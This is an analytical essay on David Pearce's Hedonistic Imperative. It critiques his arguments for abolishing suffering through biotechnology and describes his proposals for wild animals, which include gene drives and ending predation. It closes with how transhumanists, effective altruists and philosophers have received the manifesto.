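Pearce says that the project does not depend on negative utilitarianism, and that utilitarians who value pleasure should support it too because it would produce so much pleasure. In section 2.8, he adds that it would remove some standard complaints about utilitarianism. Critics say the theory requires people to give away nearly everything they own, permits murder or torture when the total outcome is better, and requires impossible calculations. Pearce replies that in a world without suffering, nobody would need the money, nobody would commit murder, and no action could have painful long-term effects. He may be right about that world, but the complaints still apply to people who use the theory before they reach it.

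In Objection 26, Pearce also appeals to people who aren't utilitarians. Most of them, he says, value suffering for what it does, such as warning us of danger or making us think. If gradients of bliss can serve the same purposes, these people lose nothing by giving up the unpleasantness, and all they need to support the project is "an absence of malice". This assumes that gradients of bliss can replace suffering in these roles, which is still unknown. The argument also leaves out people who think that some suffering is right in itself. Someone may believe, without malice, that a murderer deserves to feel remorse or that a widow's grief is the proper response to her husband's death.

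His best moral argument, in Objection 35, concerns anaesthesia. William Morton demonstrated it publicly in Boston in 1846, and within a year surgeons across the world were using ether or chloroform, with little idea of the long-term risks. Pearce thinks they were right not to wait, since surgery without anaesthesia could amount to torture. But he would demand much better evidence of safety for a drug that made contented people happier.

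This argument requires only the belief that relieving severe suffering is more urgent than adding to happiness. Many people already hold that belief, and it does not imply that anyone should end the world. But the argument supports less than Pearce wants. The abolitionist project covers both a patient in suicidal despair and someone who is occasionally bored, and the case for taking risks is much weaker for the second.

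### Is value as real as redness?

Pearce compares value to color to answer the objection that moral claims are only opinions. A woman who dreams of a red bus experiences red even though no light reaches her eyes. Pearce thinks experiences are brain states, so he counts redness as part of the physical world even if it exists only in minds. He thinks the same is true of value. Some experiences feel valuable, this quality belongs to certain brain states, and a person who reports it speaks truly or falsely. He doesn't simply equate value with happiness, but he thinks people find happiness valuable unless they have a reason not to. On his view, scientists who knew which brain states had this quality could therefore produce more value, even in a brain in a vat.

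Pearce considers four objections to this and answers most of them with a theory of perception. He thinks nobody perceives the outside world directly, because each brain runs its own simulation of it. He illustrates this with a fable about people who never wake up and whose bodies act out their dreams. Natural selection favours those whose dreams happen to match their surroundings, and eventually the dreamers are able to build skyscrapers in their sleep.

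The first objection is that people who call something good are usually talking about the world, not their own feelings. A woman who says famine relief is good, for example, is talking about the food and the people it keeps alive. Pearce answers that the world she is talking about is her brain's simulation, so the value she finds in that world really is part of it.

Next, he considers the objection that people make contradictory value judgements, which can't all be true. He replies that the judgements don't contradict each other, because each person is describing a different simulation. But then a critic who finds universal bliss repulsive would also be giving a true report of his own simulation, and Pearce could not tell him he was wrong. This is a problem for Pearce because he wrote the manifesto to persuade people who disagree with him, which requires that he and they be talking about the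 same thing.

The third objection concerns Hitler, who sincerely thought that persecuting Jews was morally valuable. Pearce answers that Hitler was fighting hateful figures in his own simulated world and wrongly located their evil in real people. He calls this "an epistemic rather than evaluative failure" and says that what made Hitler's actions wrong was their effect on others. But a torturer could accept Pearce's whole theory of perception, know that his victim is innocent and in agony, and still find the agony valuable without making any factual mistake. Pearce can say that the victim's pain outweighs the torturer's satisfaction, but on his theory the satisfaction still adds something good to the world.

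The last objection is that Pearce confuses what people value with what is valuable. He replies that it makes no sense to ask whether an experience that feels painful is really painful, and that the same is true of an experience that feels valuable. At most, this shows that the feeling exists. Redness also exists, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to make more of it. Pearce needs to explain why one person's experience should give anyone else a duty, and the analogy with colour doesn't explain this. He comes close to admitting the problem in section 2.20, where he allows that valuable experiences may be only "glorified tickles" and claims no more than a prima facie case.

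The argument also conflicts with the previous one, because if pleasant experiences have objective value, destroying the world would destroy a great deal of it, and negative utilitarians are wrong to give that loss no moral weight. Pearce would do better to limit the claim to pain. A person with a hand in the fire hardly needs a theory of value to see a reason to pull it out. Pearce uses this example in Objection 33 and says that a benevolent person would pull a child's hand out too, but this assumes the benevolence he was trying to justify.

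### Would it still be a good life?

Objection 10 is that chemical happiness would be false. Pearce answers that all happiness depends on brain chemistry, so none of it is false for that reason. He is right, but the US President's Council on Bioethics had a different worry in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It feared that mood-lifting drugs would detach people's feelings from what was happening in their lives, so that they felt real happiness about things that ought to trouble them.

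Pearce rejects this idea in Objection 9, where he asks why happiness should need justifying any more than redness does. The comparison helps his critics. Someone who sees red while looking at a green lawn really does experience red, but something has gone wrong, because experiences of colour are supposed to reflect our surroundings. Gradients of bliss would keep part of this connection, since good news would still feel better than bad. But even the worst news would feel good, and the Council would object to that.

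Grief is the hardest case for Pearce. In Objection 23, a friend suffers a terrible injury, and the critic says love that can't grieve is shallow. Pearce replies that the friend will still be happy, if a little less so, and that those who love her will work much harder to restore her than today's weaker-willed people could. That is a good answer for an injury but not for a death, because nobody is left to restore.

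Evidence on bereavement partly supports Pearce. George Bonanno and his colleagues (2002) followed older Americans from before they lost a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had little depression at any point, and they did not seem to have been colder people or to have had worse marriages than the others. So losing someone you love does not have to cause prolonged misery. But many of these people still had painful spells of missing their spouse, and Pearce wants to abolish those too.

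Pearce's argument about growth through hardship is stronger. In Objection 13, he describes an artist who believes she owes her success to losing her legs in an accident. He says she would have refused that trade if offered it in advance, so her belief is a comforting rationalisation. Patricia Frazier and her colleagues (2009) tested something similar by questioning students twice, about two months apart, and picking out those who had experienced a trauma in between. How much these students said they had grown was largely unrelated to how much their answers had changed. Some people may still grow through hardship, but the finding is a reason to distrust people's accounts of their own growth.

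Pearce says in Objection 15 that creative periods often resemble mild euphoria, and that happier artists would get more done. He also predicts that scientists will learn to amplify the experience of beauty directly, so that it no longer depends on artistic genius. These claims conflict, because if a change in the brain could make any canvas look sublime, painters would have less reason to paint well and their audiences would have less reason to care whether they did.

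In Objection 14, Pearce responds to the charge that he uses art and love to make crude pleasure sound respectable. He replies that they help readers imagine paradise, and that even if they have only derivative value, they will have served their purpose if they motivate people to act. Michael Hauskeller, in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), connects transhumanist forecasts with much older utopian stories, such as the medieval land of Cockaigne, where every pleasure comes without effort. He argues that such images shape the case for enhancing humans as well as decorating it. Pearce's reply fits that description rather well.

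### Consent and the control of births

Pearce says abolitionists can call themselves "fanatical libertarians" because the threat of compulsion distresses people. But this argument covers only coercion that people notice. If a government secretly put a safe, permanent mood-lifter in the water supply, it would distress nobody who didn't find out. Most libertarians would still object, and Pearce's utilitarian argument doesn't explain why they should. In Objection 22, he says compulsory euphoria would perhaps be an "objectionable, but scarcely a cruel" punishment for criminals.

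His case for letting people choose happiness is stronger. In Objection 10, he asks what right a state would have to stop adults who want to change their own moods. But he expects the choice to be permanent, because he thinks nobody who had experienced such bliss would give it up. He adds in Objection 11 that people who have tried only one way of living are in no position to judge. Yet addicts have lived both with and without a drug, and they don't want to give it up either. In his conclusion, Pearce recognises that sceptics will dismiss the verdict of blissful people for this reason, and says there may be no neutral mood from which to decide.

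Children are a different matter because they can't consent to their genes, whether those genes are chosen or left to chance. Pearce argues in Objection 34 that we would not pass on a chronic pain syndrome so that our children could be "free to choose" whether to keep it, and he sees no reason to treat inherited misery differently. The comparison is persuasive for severe depression. He goes further in Objection 35, saying that anyone who has a genetically unenriched child perpetuates the biology of suffering. That claim applies to nearly every parent who has ever lived, and it would put heavy moral pressure on parents long before any law did.

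Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that people whose parents had designed them might not be able to see their lives as their own. A higher set-point is less open to this objection than a gift for the violin, because cheerfulness is useful in almost any life a child might choose. The objection has more force against parents who pick a particular style of happiness, and Pearce expects some ambitious parents to choose an egoistic, driven kind of well-being over an empathetic one.

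Pearce's forecast of strict control over births depends on how many people the Earth can hold. In Objection 27, he puts the limit at 50 to 100 billion. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if nobody died, the population would grow from 8 billion to 50 billion in a little over 300 years, and to 100 billion in about 700. Births would eventually have to be limited, as he says, whether or not anyone wanted to abolish suffering.

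But a crowded society could limit how many children people have without controlling the children's genes. It could, for example, hand out permission to have a child by lottery. Pearce concedes in Objection 32 that controlling births doesn't guarantee happier people, yet ending all suffering would require control over genes as well. He leaves open how a society would enforce this. He suggests that drugs or genetic changes could reduce the desire for children in people who can't have them, which might make the rules less painful but would also make them harder to resist.

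The charge of eugenics is most serious against the later stages of Pearce's plan. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children and which children they have. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name, often without their consent. Pearce's early stages are different because parents would choose for themselves and for the sake of the child. But in Objection 28 he imagines societies making reproductive decisions collectively and using genetic treatment to keep genes for sociopathy out of future generations. Parents would then need permission to leave their child's temperament to chance.

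## What does it propose for other animals, and how has it been received?

Pearce thinks that most of the world's suffering happens to non-human animals. In section 1.9 of the manifesto, he argues that pain doesn't depend on language or intelligence, because the brain structures and chemicals behind pain and fear are much the same in all vertebrates. He considers whether a species with more pain cells than ours might suffer more than we do. He says that, as a negative utilitarian, he would have to conclude that such animals mattered more than people, and he hopes none exist.

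### Grown meat

Pearce compares factory farms to Nazi death camps, but he expects people to stop eating animals once something else tastes as good, rather than because of moral argument. In 1995 he predicted that within about a century, possibly sooner, biotechnology would mass-produce edible protein from cells at a competitive cost. He thought most people would find the case for animal rights compelling only then, and that this would happen even if all his other forecasts failed.

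Companies can now make such meat, but not cheaply or in large amounts. Singapore allowed the first sale of cultivated chicken in 2020, and US regulators followed in 2023. In 2025 a British shop began selling dog treats containing cultivated chicken, and Australia and New Zealand approved cultivated quail. But the American company Believer Meats, which had built a large factory in North Carolina, closed in December 2025, about two months after regulators cleared it to operate. By then seven US states had banned or suspended sales, and Texas's ban runs until September 2027. Pearce's forecast still has nearly seventy years to go, but the bans pose a problem for it because he assumed that shoppers would be free to choose the new meat.

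### Predators and their prey

If everyone became vegan, wild animals would still starve, fall ill and eat one another. In section 1.10, Pearce says people will soon decide, whether they want to or not, which species exist. He would keep herbivores in managed habitats and give them long-acting contraceptives so that their numbers didn't outgrow their food supply. He would stop breeding lions, tigers and domestic cats in their present form. He writes that cats can't help tormenting mice, but that given the laws of physics Nazis couldn't help persecuting Jews either, and nobody thinks that is a reason to let the Nazis continue.

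The Nazi comparison distracts from Pearce's point, which is about the victims. He makes it better in *Reprogramming Predators* (2009, last revised 2015). When a lion starts eating people, rangers track it down and kill it, and they don't have to think it is wicked to do so. Pearce believes a zebra can suffer about as much as a human toddler, so he asks why people protect toddlers from lions but film attacks on zebras for television.

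Pearce describes two ways to end predation. The first is to give predators contraceptives until they die out, and to control the number of prey in the same way. Wildlife managers have tried contraception on elephants in South Africa's Kruger National Park as an alternative to shooting them. The second is to keep the predators but change their behavior. Experimenters have steered rats by remote control through electrodes in the brain's reward system. Pearce suggests that similar implants, with cameras and satellite tracking, could reward lions for leaving other animals alone. Wardens would feed the lions cultivated meat. Engineers could also remove the prey's fear of predators once it had no use.

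Pearce's example of a reformed predator is Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted at least six baby oryxes between 2002 and 2004. Such behaviour is odd for a lion and can end badly, as it did when another lion ate the first calf. Pearce's plan would need every predator in an area to change at once.

The scheme is easier to imagine for lions than for most animals. Pearce says Africa has about 30,000 lions, few enough to track individually. Nobody could fit implants to every spider or herring, and for the oceans the manifesto relies on self-replicating nanorobots, which nobody has built. Pearce calls the abolitionist project "more of a sketch than a blueprint" and says ecologists would have to model the side effects before anyone tried it.

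### Gene drives

In *Compassionate Biology* (2016), Pearce proposes using gene drives, which might reach small and numerous animals without nanorobots. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so the animal has two copies and nearly all of its offspring inherit one. Researchers can build gene drives with CRISPR, a cheap gene-editing tool that is easy to direct to a chosen DNA sequence.

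Pearce was excited because a gene drive can spread through a population quickly. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies of a gene carry a perfect drive that does the animals no harm. An animal lacks the drive only if it inherits an ordinary copy from both parents, so the share of ordinary copies shrinks from 0.99 to 0.99², then 0.99⁴, and so on. After nine generations it is 0.99⁵¹², or less than 1 per cent. Pearce estimates that the spread would take two or three years in a fast-breeding insect, two or three decades in a small vertebrate and two or three centuries in elephants. Nine elephant generations of 25 years come to 225 years, so his figures are about right for a drive that works perfectly.

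He would use the drives to spread through wild species the equivalents of human variants of the gene SCN9A that seem to leave people with unusually low sensitivity to pain but otherwise healthy. He doesn't want to disable the gene in animals, as it was in the Pakistani children who felt no pain. This aim is more modest than the manifesto's, since he calls the result a "low pain" biosphere, not a painless one.

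Pearce puts the cost at $10,000 or less per species, and several hundred million dollars for the whole biosphere. Elsewhere he puts the number of vertebrate species at about 50,000, which would cost $500 million at $10,000 each. His total therefore seems to leave out insects and other invertebrates, which make up most animal species. The $10,000 also can't cover much more than making the gene drive. Studying the drive's effects on the species, its predators and what it eats would cost far more.

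Pearce acknowledges that using gene drives to reduce animals' pain could fail in several ways. The channel that SCN9A codes for also helps animals smell, so a mouse that felt less pain might be worse at smelling a cat. If the change made animals even slightly less likely to survive, natural selection would favour those in which the gene drive had stopped working, and somebody would have to release a new version. He also worries that terrorists or well-meaning amateurs could use gene drives.

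*Will Gene Drives Reduce Wild-Animal Suffering*, an essay on researcher Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, praises Pearce's proposal but warns that lowering pain sensitivity in all animals would dramatically change ecosystems. This is a serious difficulty because animals that guard their injuries less carefully will die at a different rate, as will the animals that depend on them.

No engineered gene drive had reached the wild by the start of 2026. Most of the work concerns mosquitoes that carry malaria. In December 2025 researchers in Tanzania reported that mosquitoes built to carry a drive blocked malaria parasites taken from infected children, but they kept the insects in a secure laboratory. A few months earlier Burkina Faso had ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop its work there, although the modified mosquitoes the group had released contained no drive. Gene drives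 are harder to make work in mammals. When researchers in California tested a CRISPR drive in mice in 2019, it copied itself in females but not in males.

Some of the scientists involved think about animal suffering. Kevin Esvelt, who helped invent CRISPR gene drives, asks whether people would be responsible for suffering in nature if they could prevent it but chose not to. In MIT Media Lab's *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology*, he lists preventing animal suffering among the possible uses and says that only nonprofits should develop the technology for the foreseeable future.

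### Should people intervene in nature?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan brought the question to a wide audience in *The Meat Eaters* (2010), which first appeared in the *New York Times*. He asked whether people should replace carnivorous species with herbivorous ones if they could do it with little sacrifice. He concluded that "we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species", provided this didn't cause more harm than it prevented. Replying to critics, he stressed that condition and said he might have done better to write about reducing predation.

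McMahan's *The Moral Problem of Predation* sets out the argument more fully. Suffering is bad for whoever feels it, so anyone able to prevent it has some reason to. Martha Nussbaum had written that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger kills it as when a human does. McMahan agrees, but he thinks people have a stronger duty not to cause suffering than to prevent it, so ending factory farming should come first. This is a good answer to the objection that concern about predation distracts from how people treat farm animals.

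McMahan also thinks that an animal killed young loses the good life it could have had. If he is right, Pearce's low-pain gene drive would solve only part of the problem, because a gazelle that felt little as it died would still lose the rest of its life.

Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises. Alison Hills argues that utilitarianism would oblige people to police nature, which she counts as evidence against utilitarianism. McMahan replies that most people's intuitions about animals are as suspect as slave-owners' intuitions about slavery. That is a reason to distrust the intuitions, but it doesn't show that the opposite view is true. Lori Gruen, who writes in defence of animals, denies that the main moral theories require people to end predation, and adds that human interventions in nature often do serious damage.

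McMahan accepts that the risk of havoc rules out almost any attempt to reduce predation now. Without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved, and so suffer more than before. He hopes that ecologists will eventually learn to prevent this, and points to islands whose ecosystems have flourished for long periods without predators of conscious animals. He would control the herbivores by sterilising some of them, much as Pearce would. The islands are encouraging, but their animals had a very long time to adapt to life without such predators, and the animals of a savanna that lost its lions over fifty years would not.

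Kyle Johannsen comes closest to Pearce among academic philosophers. *Editing Nature* (Johannsen 2020) argues that gene drives would be kinder than fences and continual contraception, because researchers would have to capture and experiment on only a few animals, and the rest would stay free. He proposes "daisy-chain" drives, which stop spreading after some generations, so that a country could keep its neighbour's drive out of its own wildlife.

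But Johannsen disagrees with Pearce about the goal. He would rather turn carnivores into herbivores, and make animals that have huge numbers of young have fewer and look after them better. If that proved impossible, he would remove some animals' capacity to suffer. He opposes exterminating predators because a world with many flourishing animals is better than a world with few, and because diverse ecosystems are more stable. He makes an exception for creatures such as the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living mammals. Even that exception is contested. In 2025 a group led by the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick discussed the screwworm in *Science* and concluded that deliberately making a species extinct might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

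Johannsen's case depends on how bad wild lives are. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the population stays the same size, on average only two of her young will survive to replace her and her mate. The other 1,998 will die before then, many within days. Clare Palmer replies in *The Value of Wild Nature* (2021) that Johannsen needs much more evidence that most wild animals live terrible lives, and that he fails to recognise how much wildness itself matters. Johannsen answers in *Defending Wild Animal Ethics* (2022) that most sentient wild animals have bad lives, but that the minority who reach maturity probably have lives worth living.

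Much therefore depends on whether very young animals feel anything. A tadpole that dies on its first day adds to total suffering only if it can suffer, and nobody has a test for that. In 2024 a large group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is a realistic possibility that all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, are conscious. That possibility is a good reason to avoid boiling lobsters alive, but a much weaker reason to rebuild an ecosystem, because a mistake there could harm the animals that certainly do feel.

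Palmer's other objection, about wildness, is hard for Pearce to accept because he thinks only experiences have value. In section 1.10 of the manifesto, he points out that animal lovers who would hate to lose the big cats are unlikely to be hunted or eaten by them. But someone can think a forest is worth more for having developed without human control and still feel sorry for the animals that suffer in it. Such a person might support treating sick animals or wiping out a parasite but oppose managing all of nature.

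### Pearce among the transhumanists

Pearce found his first organised audience among transhumanists. Nick Bostrom was a philosophy postgraduate in London when he read the manifesto and sent Pearce some questions. Pearce told Vallinder (2011) that Bostrom then suggested an umbrella organisation for transhumanists. Pearce hesitated because he doubted that ending suffering was central to the transhumanist agenda. The two men founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, which later became Humanity+.

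Twenty-two people, including Pearce and Bostrom, wrote the first version of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). The current version, adopted in 2009, supports "the well-being of all sentience", which covers animals and any future artificial minds. It also lists involuntary suffering among the things people might overcome, where the earlier text had only "suffering". The later wording is closer to Pearce's, but with so many authors, nobody can say how much of this is due to him. The declaration doesn't commit its supporters to abolishing suffering and doesn't mention predators.

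Bostrom gives the manifesto a paragraph in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, his 2005 history of the movement. He describes Pearce's view as a "distinctive flavor" of transhumanism, alongside others concerned with liberty, democracy or longer life. By then the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The movement Pearce had helped to start included his cause, but most of its members had joined for other reasons.

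A few transhumanists go further than Pearce. George Dvorsky, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has argued that people should raise the intelligence of all animals so that they can join humanity's descendants. Pearce himself turned to intelligence in "The Biointelligence Explosion" (2012), which predicts that people will become superintelligent by editing their own genomes. He connects this idea to the manifesto through his view that a full superintelligence would understand the feelings of other creatures as well as solve problems.

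### Effective altruists and groups that focus on suffering

Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and some of them worry a great deal about wild animals. A few who want to edit the genes of people or wild animals say their ideas come from Pearce. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, edited a collection of Pearce's essays in 2017. Pearce also advises Herbivorize Predators, an organisation that wants to find out how to turn carnivores into herbivores, an aim that comes almost directly from *Reprogramming Predators*.

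Concern for wild animals has other sources. Steve Sapontzis argued in 1984 that people should prevent predation whenever doing so would cause less suffering than it prevented. In 1995, the year of Pearce's manifesto, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of "welfare biology" in a journal article. The charity Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into how wild animals fare, is much closer to Ng than to Pearce. It aims to improve their lives but has no plan to abolish predators or pain.

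Pearce is also an adviser to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the future, and to the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, which campaigns for better access to pain relief, such as morphine for dying patients. Both agree with him that severe suffering is especially urgent, but neither group's work depends on his biological programme.

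### Philosophers and the press

Power's *The End of Suffering*, published in *Philosophy Now* in 2006, is sympathetic to the manifesto. It cites a poll for the BBC in which 72 per cent of people said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Yet 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness instead of the greatest wealth. People can want happiness without wanting it from a pill, so the way Pearce's project sounds could put people off.

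Bostrom told Power that Pearce's most important insight was that changing brains directly would eventually increase happiness far more than changing people's surroundings. He advised going slowly, because emotions such as jealousy and sadness have functions, and "fools will build fool's paradises". He also thought the core idea didn't depend on Pearce's utilitarianism, since anyone can agree that much suffering is unnecessary.

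Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist who edited the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, objected that a perfectly happy society would lose out to one whose members sacrificed happiness for wealth and status. Pearce gave him the same answer he gives to Huxley, and added that low-ranking rats stop submitting when experimenters give them Prozac. Charlton accepted that happy people can be motivated, but still thought that a country which made its citizens a little less happy and more willing to sacrifice themselves would win. The rat experiments aren't evidence against this, because they concern individuals, while Charlton was talking about competition between states.

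The proposal for predators brought Pearce more attention. In the online discussion *McMahan on predation and intervention in nature* (2010), he welcomed *The Meat Eaters* as a "landmark" that would make it easier for others to agree in public without seeming to be cranks. He also asked for a scholarly book on the subject, and Johannsen's, published ten years later, is roughly what he wanted. In 2014 the website io9 interviewed him under the headline *The Radical Plan to Eliminate Earth's Predatory Species*. The interviewer, Dvorsky, already agreed with much of the plan but asked about the ecological role of predators. Pearce replied that predators do limit herbivore populations, but that people could do this with contraception and cause less suffering.

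Academic writers have given the manifesto much less space. Besides Bostrom's paragraph and Hauskeller's article on transhumanist utopias, Jeanine Thweatt-Bates discusses Pearce on about four pages of *Cyborg Selves* (2012), a theological book about the posthuman, and Jozef Keulartz mentions him in a 2016 journal article on whether people should stop predation. None of these is a full study of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, though there are surely other short discussions. By contrast, within two years of Johannsen's book, the journal *Philosophia* published four philosophers' commentaries on it and his reply. In his exchange with Joy for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary in 2025, Pearce explains his own position, so it isn't an outside review.
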